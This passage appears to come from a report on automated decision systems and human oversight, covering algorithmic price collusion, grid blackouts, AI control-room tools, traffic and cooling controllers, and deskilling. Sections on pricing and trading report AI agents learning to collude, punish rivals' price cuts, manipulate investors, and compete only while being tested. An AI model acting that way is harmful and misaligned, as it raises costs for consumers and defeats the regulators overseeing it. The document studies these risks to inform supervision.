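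Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting automated pricing. In areas with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it and rose if both did. An early version of the study estimated that rise at 28% and found that it began about a year after both stations had switched.

Better demand prediction alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped stations with no competitors and stations that were the only adopters in their area. The delay is consistent with programs gradually learning to stop undercutting each other. But Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted the software from the stations' behaviour and never saw the programs, so they could not check whether those programs punished price cuts. Human managers may also have stopped cutting prices after noticing that a rival now matched every cut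 within minutes.

### Collusion in trading

Traders who know something about a share's true value can collude by trading less on that knowledge. If they all buy heavily, the price rises at once and the opportunity to profit disappears. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated such traders and found that, in some conditions, the AI traders earned almost as much as a full cartel. Hall explains that in quiet markets the programs learned to hold back until a price movement suggested that somebody had traded aggressively, and then to trade aggressively themselves. This is similar to the punishment pattern in Calvano's market.

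The programs also held back in noisy markets, where they could not tell who had moved the price, but there they did so because aggressive trades sometimes lost money by bad luck and they learned to avoid them. The same weakness made the Q-learners in the ECB experiment pull out of the fund, but here it was profitable because all the programs became too cautious together. Prices carried less information, and other investors found it harder to trade. Neither result required the programs to intend anything, and the one in noisy markets did not require them to respond to each other.

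Dou and Goldstein have since studied agents that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, the speculators might buy together to start a rise, wait for these investors to push the price higher, and then sell to them. In February 2025, InvestmentNews quoted Barr as also warning that profit-seeking agents might come to manipulate markets together and fuel bubbles and crashes. This would combine collusion with herding, because a few colluding systems would profit by making many others herd.

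### RealPage and the price of rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that the software helped landlords avoid competing with each other. The plaintiffs said RealPage had about 80% of the market for such software.

Landlords who used RealPage's software gave the company confidential data, such as the rents tenants had actually agreed to pay, the length of their leases and how many flats were empty. The software combined this data from many landlords to recommend a rent to each one. This is more useful than knowing the advertised rents. Suppose a landlord with ten empty flats sees a rival advertising at $2,000. If she fears that the rival is quietly offering a month free, she may cut her own rent. If the rival's leases show no such discount, the software can recommend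 that she wait. Her rent then depends on the rival's data, even though she may never see it. The Justice Department also alleged that some features made the software more likely to recommend raising rents than lowering them.

ProPublica and RealPage disagree about how often landlords followed the recommendations. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation led to many of the lawsuits, reported that landlords accepted as many as 90%. RealPage has said they accepted fewer than half for new leases, and stressed that they were free to refuse and that the software sometimes recommended rent cuts. The two figures may count different things, since a landlord who changes a recommended rent of $2,000 to $1,990 has rejected the recommendation but still used it. According to the complaint, staff could accept recommendations automatically but had to give reasons for refusing, which discourages disagreement,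 as it would for a planning officer.

Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that buildings with pricing software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times, which suggests that the software responded to demand. But they also found that coordination among landlords fitted the rent data better than each landlord pursuing only its own profit. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat.

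Most of the cases were settled without a ruling on whether the software had broken the law. Twenty-six property companies agreed in October 2025 to pay tenants more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest American landlord. In November, RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. Under its terms, the software may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and any confidential data used to train RealPage's models must be at least a year old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limit price cuts, and accept a monitor.

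New laws went further. San Francisco banned landlords from using such software in 2024, and several other cities followed. In October 2025, New York became the first state to ban it, with a law aimed at software that recommends rents by collecting and analysing information from several landlords. The same month, California passed a law that covers every industry. It forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. It also makes it easier to bring a case to court.

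### Proving an agreement nobody made

American law punishes competitors who agree on prices, but a firm may legally watch its rivals' prices and match them. Prosecutors therefore need evidence of an agreement. That evidence was easy to find in the 2015 case of David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon. He had agreed on prices with other sellers and then written code to carry out the agreement, so his messages and his code both served as evidence.

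Calvano's programs would leave no such evidence. A prosecutor who obtained all 3,375 scores would not find an instruction to punish price cuts, and the owner could truthfully testify that she had told the program only to make a profit. Prosecutors usually ask whom the owner spoke to and why she chose the price, but she spoke to nobody and does not know why the program chose it. That leaves them without the evidence of intent on which these cases normally rely, though her ignorance does not prove her innocence.

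Language models may write down their plans, and some of the notes in the experiment by Fish and colleagues mentioned wanting to avoid price wars. A prosecutor would want to read such notes. But a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and a firm may lawfully decide on its own to avoid a price war.

The RealPage cases could proceed because they didn't depend on explaining the algorithm. In 2023, the judge in the tenants' case found that the most persuasive sign of an agreement was that each landlord gave RealPage its confidential data, knowing that its competitors did the same and that RealPage would use all of it to recommend rents. A similar case against Las Vegas hotels that shared pricing software failed. The judge found no claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels could reject its recommendations. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2025.

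Rules about shared software and confidential data are practical because investigators can check contracts and data feeds even if nobody understands the model. But they would not cover two petrol stations that each use their own program and react only to the other's posted prices. To cover them, lawmakers would have to restrict what pricing programs may do even when firms have no agreement. This risks punishing a firm for responding sensibly to its rivals, so a regulator would first need good evidence that the programs were keeping prices high.

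### Tests a supervisor can run

A financial regulator can measure herding without understanding any of the models. It could send the same market data to every large firm, ask each to run its systems on it, and collect the orders the systems would have placed. The data should include calm days, past crashes and invented shocks. If the orders from 100 systems had a correlation of 0.05 on calm days and 0.6 in a crash, the systems would go from behaving like 17 independent systems to fewer than two. Firms could keep their models secret but would have to name the suppliers, so the regulator could see whether systems built on the same model moved together.

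This replay uses fixed prices, so it doesn't show how the systems react to each other's trades. For that, the regulator needs a simulated market in which orders change the price. The regulator could run ten copies of one system, then ten different systems with the same amount of money, and compare how far the price falls after the same bad news. Hall recommends testing trading programs together in this way and searching for the inputs that produce the worst behaviour, since a tiny change in prices might switch a neural network from buying to selling. The same simulation could test remedies before anyone imposes them, and BIS lists the study of interventions among the aims of Project Logos.

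A competition authority can repeat Calvano's test on commercial pricing programs by forcing one to cut its price and watching how the others respond. It should also calculate whether the cut is profitable after that response. If it is, the program had failed to find a profitable price cut, and its owner may be able to fix that with better training. If the cut is unprofitable because the others lower their prices in return and then raise them again, the authority has found the pattern that sustains a cartel.

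For a service like RealPage's, the authority can run the software with and without rivals' confidential data and compare the recommended rents. If the average recommended rent for 1,000 flats drops from $2,000 to $1,960 without the data, sharing it adds $40. Some of that increase could come from better forecasts, so the authority should repeat the test for months when demand was weak. Better forecasts should then lower rents, while coordination would tend to keep them up.

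Authorities can also watch real prices, as Assad and colleagues did, but they should not have to guess which firms use the software. If firms had to report which pricing system they use and when they started using it, an authority could compare markets where one competitor has adopted such a system with markets where all have. This check is slow, since the German margins took about a year to rise, but it covers real customers and rivals, which a simulation can only approximate. It would also reveal an agent that competes when it detects a test and stops competing afterwards. Hall also wants tests for this problem, to show whether a trading system has learned to follow the rules or only to avoid getting caught.

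## Keeping operators aware of what automated grids and city systems are doing

A power grid can collapse in under two minutes, whereas high petrol prices can last for months before anyone suspects the software. Grid controllers therefore need situational awareness, an understanding of what the automatic systems are doing now and what they will do next. They cannot approve each action, but they have to notice when the automation has stopped working or is making things worse. Traffic engineers and building managers have a similar job, usually with more time and less at stake.

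### What grid software decides

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and software does most of the matching. Forecasting programs predict demand, wind and sunshine. A day ahead, another program chooses which power stations should run, because a large one may need hours to start. A dispatch program then sets how much each station produces, and faster controls correct the remaining differences within seconds. Protective relays disconnect a line or generator within a fraction of a second if they measure a dangerous current or voltage.

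Dispatch is the easiest of these decisions to explain. Suppose a city needs 100 MW. A power station next to it charges €50 per MWh. A distant one charges €20, but its power has to travel over a line that can carry at most 60 MW. If the distant station produces x MW, the program has to minimise the hourly cost

20x + 50(100 − x), with x no greater than 60.

Each megawatt moved from the expensive station to the cheap one saves €30 an hour, so the program uses the line's full capacity. The cheap station then produces 60 MW and the expensive one 40 MW, at a total cost of €3,200 an hour. If the line could carry 61 MW, the cost would fall to €3,170, so one more megawatt of capacity is worth €30 an hour. Economists call this figure the shadow price of the limit, and the optimiser calculates it along with the answer.

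Many American markets use these figures to charge a different price at each location. In the example, power costs €50 in the city, because the expensive station would supply the next megawatt, and €20 at the cheap station. The city pays €5,000 an hour and the two stations receive €3,200. The market operator collects the remaining €1,800, which is €30 for each of the 60 MW on the crowded line. Most European countries have a single price across a large zone, so the price does not show which lines within the zone are full.

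The shadow price shows a controller that the expensive station is running because the line is full. A neural network trained to imitate the optimiser might also produce 60 and 40, but it would not necessarily identify the line or calculate the €30. The controller could change the limit to 61 MW and see whether the network's answer changed, but she would have to guess which of the grid's thousands of limits to try.

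The optimiser's explanation is only as reliable as its data. If an engineer enters a limit of 60 MW for a line that can safely carry 45, the program will still calculate a shadow price of €30 and overload the line. The choice of which stations to start is also harder to explain with prices, because a station is either on or off and its start-up cost is the same however much power it then produces.

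### The hour that Ohio's controllers lost

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs what FirstEnergy's controllers knew that afternoon.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened | What the controllers knew |
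|---|---|---|
| 2:14 | The alarm software stalled | Nothing on their screens showed that it had failed |
| 2:27 | A major line, Star–South Canton, disconnected and reconnected | They got no alarm, and dismissed a neighbouring utility's call about it |
| 2:41 and 2:54 | The main server failed, then its backup | The servers paged the IT staff, who did not tell the controllers |
| 3:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree and disconnected | They got no alarm |
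| 3:08 | IT staff restarted the main server and thought they had fixed it | They did not know that the alarm software was still frozen |
| 3:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touched a tree and disconnected | They got no alarm |
| 3:41 | Star–South Canton disconnected for good | A minute later, a controller told the IT staff that the alarms were not working |

The rest of the control system generally kept collecting correct data. If the controllers had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the lines slowly, screen by screen. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, and when callers reported trouble, they trusted their own outdated information.

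The backup server did not help because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there, and the server failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff thought the restart at 3:08 had fixed the problem because their diagnostics checked whether the programs were running, not whether an alarm would sound. A call to the control room or a test alarm would have shown that the alarms still did not work. By 3:42, the IT staff could have restarted the entire control system, but the controllers thought the grid was too precarious to lose the information they still had.

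FirstEnergy's regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. But MISO's screens showed the change as the status of individual switches, and its staff had to look up which line those switches belonged to. Its program for estimating the state of the whole grid also produced no usable result until 3:41.

The lines failed while carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, because FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. A dispatch program that relied on those ratings would have classed all three lines as safe. At 4:06, another major line disconnected and the failure spread across the Northeast. Investigators calculated that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented the spread. The controllers therefore had an hour after the first line failed to make that cut, but for more than half of it they didn't know that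 their alarms had failed.

The fault was in ordinary code that a programmer could in principle read, but there were four million lines of it, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), so nobody was going to find the bug that afternoon. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames the people and organisations whose decisions made the failure possible. This is fair, because FirstEnergy could have had its alarm system report its own failure but had not.

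### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage rose too high. This had never before caused a blackout in Europe, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the investigators appointed by Europe's grid operators and regulators.

Controllers manage voltage through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment with coils or capacitors without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a power line absorbs more reactive power when heavily loaded, so the voltage rises when less power flows.

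Shortly after noon, the Spanish grid oscillated for about five minutes and then for another three. Controllers reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France, and disconnected some reactors, which are coils that hold the voltage down. These measures stopped the oscillations but left the voltage higher. At about 12:26 p.m., controllers ordered additional conventional power stations in the south to start, but these needed an hour and a half to do so, according to Ferrandon-Cervantes and Alvarez-Bustos in *The Iberian blackout*.

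Spanish rules required solar and wind farms to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A farm that produced 100 MW and absorbed 10 units of reactive power would absorb only 5 units at 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. From 12:32:00, the output of large solar and wind farms fell by about 500 MW in under a minute, so they absorbed less and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57, an automatic relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Over the next 21 seconds, another 1,655 MW disconnected. Each loss raised the voltage further, which caused more disconnections.

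Some of the relays disconnected generators at voltages they should have tolerated. Automatic load shedding, the standard response to a shortage of generation, then cut off customers, but this raised the voltage further. Bialek notes that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid. Relays also cut the lines to France, which kept the failure from spreading to the rest of Europe. The collapse was complete by 12:33:24.

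Just before the collapse, the voltage on the main grid was within its limits. According to pv magazine, the controllers had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were absorbing. They also couldn't see most rooftop solar. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, found that the voltage had been unusually sensitive all morning, including to the controllers' own actions. This was a warning sign, but one that is easier to recognise in recordings than on a screen during a busy shift.

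About 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still disconnected at 12:32. Controllers had to decide to connect each reactor and then do it by hand, and they ran out of time. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

Controllers in Ohio did not know that anything was wrong during the hour they had to act. Those in Spain knew about the voltage, but had only 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected. A better display might have led them to reconnect reactors or call for power stations earlier, but it could not have helped in those 27 seconds. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the investigators recommend both a live display of reactive reserves and automatic control of reactors.

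The investigators attribute the Iberian blackout to fixed rules, badly chosen relay settings, manual switching, and conventional generators that absorbed less reactive power than they should have. None of these involves machine learning. A lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, was not the cause either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the investigators' conclusion that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's.

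Even so, nobody fully understood the system. The investigators could not explain some of the disconnections, partly because the owners had no fault records. Some conventional generators seem to have kept the manufacturer's default settings instead of using the full range the grid rules required. Bialek expects such problems to become more common. Solar and wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, whose behaviour depends on software. Engineers understand a single inverter well but not how thousands interact. The first oscillation came from the controls of one such plant.

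Spain has since begun to use these inverters to control voltage. In October 2025, the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) authorised the first renewable plants to do so in real time. This should make a repeat less likely, but it also gives the controllers more automatic equipment to monitor.

### AI in the control room

The AI tools now in or near control rooms mostly give advice. GridOptions, which the Dutch operator TenneT uses, searches for ways to relieve congested lines by switching connections at substations. It weighs the load on each line, now and after a possible failure, against the number and complexity of the switching actions. Even simple plans could reduce congestion on a line by 10–20%, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025).

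GridOptions gives controllers evidence for and against several plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that this is because controllers can only accept or reject a single recommendation, which might lead them to trust it too much or too little. That is plausible but needs testing with controllers. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists did worse with a list of diagnoses than with a single one, although the list didn't include evidence for each option.

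Koster's (2025) master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes two half-shifts in a TenneT control room with eight controllers. They often consulted forecasts, but these did not always match what the grid was doing, so the controllers had to compensate with manual checks. At least one case of congestion had not been forecast. This is a problem for GridOptions, because a plan computed up to a day ahead can solve a problem that never appears and miss one that does. Koster suggests that software could continuously compare forecasts with live measurements and warn controllers when the two diverge. Two half-shifts are too few to show how often forecasts are wrong, and the visit did not test whether GridOptions improves decisions.

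Researchers have also used trial and error in simulated grids to train models to switch connections. These models often learn to do nothing, because the usual layout is satisfactory most of the time and better ones are rare. If the usual layout is satisfactory in 98% of hours, a model that never acts will be right 98% of the time but won't help when the layout needs to change. Operators should therefore test such a model on the hours when lines are overloaded, and not rely on its average score.

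AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, is developing assistants that recommend actions in real time. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a paper from the project, presents such assistants as a way to avoid full automation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe one design in which the assistant alerts the controller in advance when it has low confidence in its action, which would give the controller time to study the problem before taking over. This works only if the assistant correctly identifies when it is likely to make a mistake.

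Grid operators are adopting language models more slowly. In 2024, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory proposed eGridGPT, which would read procedures and live data, suggest an action, and test it on a simulated copy of the grid before a human controller decides. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes AI agents that set up and run conventional grid simulations and record each step. Experts would then validate the results.

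Using a conventional simulator is sensible because engineers can check its calculations without understanding the language model. But the agent chooses what to simulate. If it doesn't account for a line that is out for maintenance, the simulator will correctly calculate the flows on a grid where that line is in service. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) warns that new kinds of failure appear when language models are connected to tools and operational decisions. A controller should therefore see the assumptions of each study next to its result.

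### Automated power trading

Software also decides when batteries buy and sell electricity. Suppose a battery charges at €40 per MWh and loses 15% of the energy before selling it. Each megawatt-hour it sells has cost €40 ÷ 0.85, or about €47, and wear might add €10, so it breaks even at about €57. But if the software forecasts a price of €140 at seven in the evening, it should not sell at €90 at five. It will set its price at about €140, because selling at five means giving up the later sale.

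The right bid therefore depends on a forecast that nobody else can see. An outsider who sees a battery's power offered at €140 when the market price is €90 can't tell whether the bidding program has forecast a shortage or is withholding power to raise the price. The hidden forecasts are also a problem for the grid's controllers, because many batteries with similar forecasts may switch from charging to selling at the same moment.

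In Australia's main electricity market, which sets a new price every five minutes, many batteries use automatic bidding software such as Tesla's Autobidder. A company that changes its bid has to give a brief, specific and verifiable reason. The regulator can easily check the reason if the software reacted to a published forecast. If it reacted to a forecast from its own neural network, the company would have to keep that forecast and its inputs so that the reason could be verified.

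A battery's owner can also bid to supply reserves that the battery cannot deliver. For several months in 2019, the owner of the Hornsdale battery in South Australia offered and was paid for emergency reserves that the battery could not fully provide. The market operator noticed in October, when a power station in Queensland failed and the battery delivered less than promised. A court fined the owner A$900,000 in 2022. Until the power station failed, the controllers' figures had included reserves that did not exist, so a grid operator needs to test how batteries respond as well as check their bids.

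### Traffic signals

Adaptive traffic signals change their timing to suit the traffic. SCOOT, which British researchers developed in the 1970s, uses detectors in the road to predict the queue at each junction. Shortly before a light is due to change, SCOOT calculates whether changing it a few seconds earlier or later would reduce delays. It also adjusts the timing between neighbouring junctions so that cars released by one light reach the next on green. In early British trials, delays were about 12% lower than with good, up-to-date fixed timings.

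Surtrac, a traffic-signal system from Carnegie Mellon University, lets each junction plan its own timing and send its neighbours a forecast of the traffic it will release. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *Smart Urban Signal Networks*, tested it at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Travel times fell by about 26% and waiting times by about 41%, compared with the city's existing timings. The figures come from the system's developers and cover a small area, and the gain depends heavily on how good the old timings were.

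Cities can let these systems act alone because the fallbacks are simple enough that an engineer can predict what the lights will do without knowing why the optimiser failed. If a detector fails, the junction can give that approach a green light in every cycle, as if traffic were always waiting. If the junction loses contact with the central computer, it can follow a stored timetable. A separate safety device checks for conflicting green lights and, in American cities, switches the whole junction to flashing red if it detects them.

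It can be harder to explain why a queue has moved. Suppose new timings save 10 seconds for each of 900 drivers an hour on a main road but delay each of 100 drivers on a side street by 40 seconds. Total delay falls by about 83 minutes an hour, but a resident of the side street may reasonably ask who decided that the time saved by others justified her longer wait. With SCOOT, an engineer can show her the predicted queues and the weight each road received, and a councillor can ask for a different weight. If the city uses a learned controller, the engineer may have to rerun the same hour with different inputs to find out what caused the queue.

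Sometimes neither system contains the explanation. If drivers avoid the side street by cutting through an estate with no detectors, the program leaves their delay out of its total and records an improvement. To notice this, the city needs traffic counts from outside the controlled area.

### Cooling buildings and data centres

Cooling systems give a learned controller more time, because a building warms up slowly. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reported that its recommendations, which staff carried out themselves, had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by 40%. In 2018, it described a version that acts directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers would affect energy use and temperature. The program then picks the combination that should use the least energy within safety limits. This version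 saved about 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later.

Before the new settings take effect, the data centre's own control system checks them against its operators' limits. The program also discards actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence. If the program breaks a rule or loses contact, the ordinary rule-based controls take over, and staff can switch to them at any time. So the operators know what the system may do and what will replace it, even if they can't say why it chose a particular pump speed.

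Savings elsewhere may be smaller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% from a similar method at two other sites. A building manager should also check how the program saves energy. If it runs fewer chillers, or lets rooms stay closer to their maximum temperature, staff will have less time to react when a chiller breaks. The display should therefore show that time in minutes alongside the energy saved.

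### Displays, alarms and handovers

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse with failures. The harm was most likely when the software moved from analysing information to choosing the action. These results favour displays that show operators how the grid is changing and how much reserve is left, even when software also proposes a plan. Most of the experiments used simplified tasks, so the size of the effect in a real control room is uncertain.

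Too many alarms can be as bad as none. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) warn in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. At a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. Industry guidance suggests an average of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and treats more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. To stay within these limits, engineers have to remove alarms that require no action and group those with a common cause. For example, if one transformer failure disconnects twelve solar farms, the controller should see the transformer alarm first.

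Utilities should also test their alarm systems automatically. A separate computer could send the alarm system a test event every minute and sound its own alarm if no response arrives. This would have exposed FirstEnergy's failure at about 2:15. The test has to confirm that the alarm reaches the controller's screen, because the check at 3:08 found every program running even though the alarms were still down. A utility can also freeze the alarms in a training simulator and time how long its controllers take to notice. At FirstEnergy, it took 88 minutes for anyone to tell the IT staff that the alarms had failed.

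When software hands a task back to an operator, she needs to know what the software was doing, which limits it was close to and how long she has to act. Cassiadoro and colleagues list the ability to take manual control as one condition for control-room staff to accept a new tool. But manual control does little good if the operator gets it with 27 seconds left or has lost the skill to use it. Fast tasks such as connecting reactors therefore need an automatic fallback, and the operator needs an early warning that reserves are shrinking.

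The best evidence on handovers between people comes from hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied nine hospitals that taught doctors to hand over patients in a fixed order. Doctors gave the severity of the illness, a summary, the tasks to do and what might go wrong, and the colleague taking over repeated the main points back. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Control room operators could use the same order at the end of a shift and add which automatic systems are off, which are behaving oddly and which alarms someone has silenced.

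## Keeping the skill to work without the machine

A grid controller may get an early warning and a clear handover and still fail because she no longer knows how to run that part of the grid by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is likely in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but the machine now does the routine work that taught her how. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs more skill than before, though she has had less practice.

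Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. She warned that after years of watching the controls, an expert may have become a beginner again. She also thought that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the fewest chances to practise. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual.

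### Colonoscopy in Poland

Bainbridge's paper is an argument and does not measure how fast skills fade. For medical AI, the critical narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the loss of an ability to do a task unaided. That study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen.

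*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then switched it on or off depending on the date, so doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was installed, and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations (145 of 648) in the three months after.

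The difference is 6.05 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) = 0.0229, or 2.29 points.

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 6.05 ± 1.96 × 2.29, or about 1.6 to 10.5 points. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found growths in about 184 of the 648 patients, 39 more than they did.

The interval allows for chance but not for other changes between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they did not know how long doctors spent looking or why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest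 falls, which could happen if their earlier rates were partly due to luck.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. That seems too strong, because advanced adenomas are often larger, and a doctor who searches less carefully would probably miss small adenomas first.

Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Perhaps doctors had begun to search less carefully whether or not the AI was on, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the decline was real, trials of these systems could overstate their benefit. A trial that compared only the days with and without AI would have reported that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the rate was higher than both before AI was introduced.

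### Studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors from 2021 to 2023 at a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a high detection rate improved even without the AI, and those who started with a low one stayed about the same. The study left out novices, and its team included developers of the AI system, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

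A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI. It suggests this is because the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But distraction could explain the whole gap in cancers only if doctors using AI missed more than half of them, so differences between the patients probably explain at least part of it.

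*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Norway in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp 5 mm or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
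| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall to as low as about 23% or a rise to as high as about 31%. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a loss of two or three percentage points.

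The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. A doctor who is used to having growths pointed out may look less carefully on a day without AI, but start looking carefully again once the AI is gone for good. The results for inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret, because these doctors had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

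### Trainees who never learn the skill

A trainee who has AI from the first day may never acquire the skill that an older colleague risks losing. Berzin and Topol call this never-skilling, according to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. It is harder to detect than deskilling because there is no earlier performance to compare with, and harder to repair because the trainee has no earlier skill to refresh. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an early example from Beane's research on robotic surgery, which found that the expert at the console could control the operation with less help. Trainees therefore had less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working.

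Short experiments show how help from AI can displace learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the largest, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar while solving 11 fraction problems, and a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the control group. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%, and the AI group skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1%. The gap in skipped fraction problems, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance.

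In the fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although their scores on an earlier test were similar.

A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget how to add fractions. Those who had worked alone had practised more, and those with AI may have lost patience once they had to do the work themselves. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't say how long the effect lasts. They also did not pay people more for correct answers, and the effect may be smaller when something important depends on the answer.

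AI can also teach. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a high-school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted help from a chatbot lowered students' later scores without it, but a version designed as a tutor avoided most of the harm. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes surgical trainees who practised stitching a kidney while AI showed them the path an expert would take. They outperformed a control group on six key measures in a final test without guidance. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a study of 12 residents in which those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52, those taught by an expert scored 54 and those who studied alone scored 38.

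The radiology study is very small, but the three results fit the pattern in Liu's experiment, where people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers. The surgical trainees still had to make every stitch. A junior planning officer who edits finished reports gets much less practice at weighing applications, even if the reports are all good.

### The accountants who forgot

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a northern European accounting firm that lost a skill without noticing. Its accountants tracked how clients' buildings, machines and other assets lost value, which company accounts and tax returns record differently. If a client writes off €10,000 of a machine's price in its accounts and €25,000 in its tax return for the same year, for example, someone has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward.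 From 2008, a program did this work and produced finished tax reports.

The program was highly reliable and could show how it had processed the figures, but the accountants rarely looked. The firm trained one of them as its expert on the program and relied on her to pass on the rules. It encouraged but did not require the others to attend outside courses, and it never assessed their skills.
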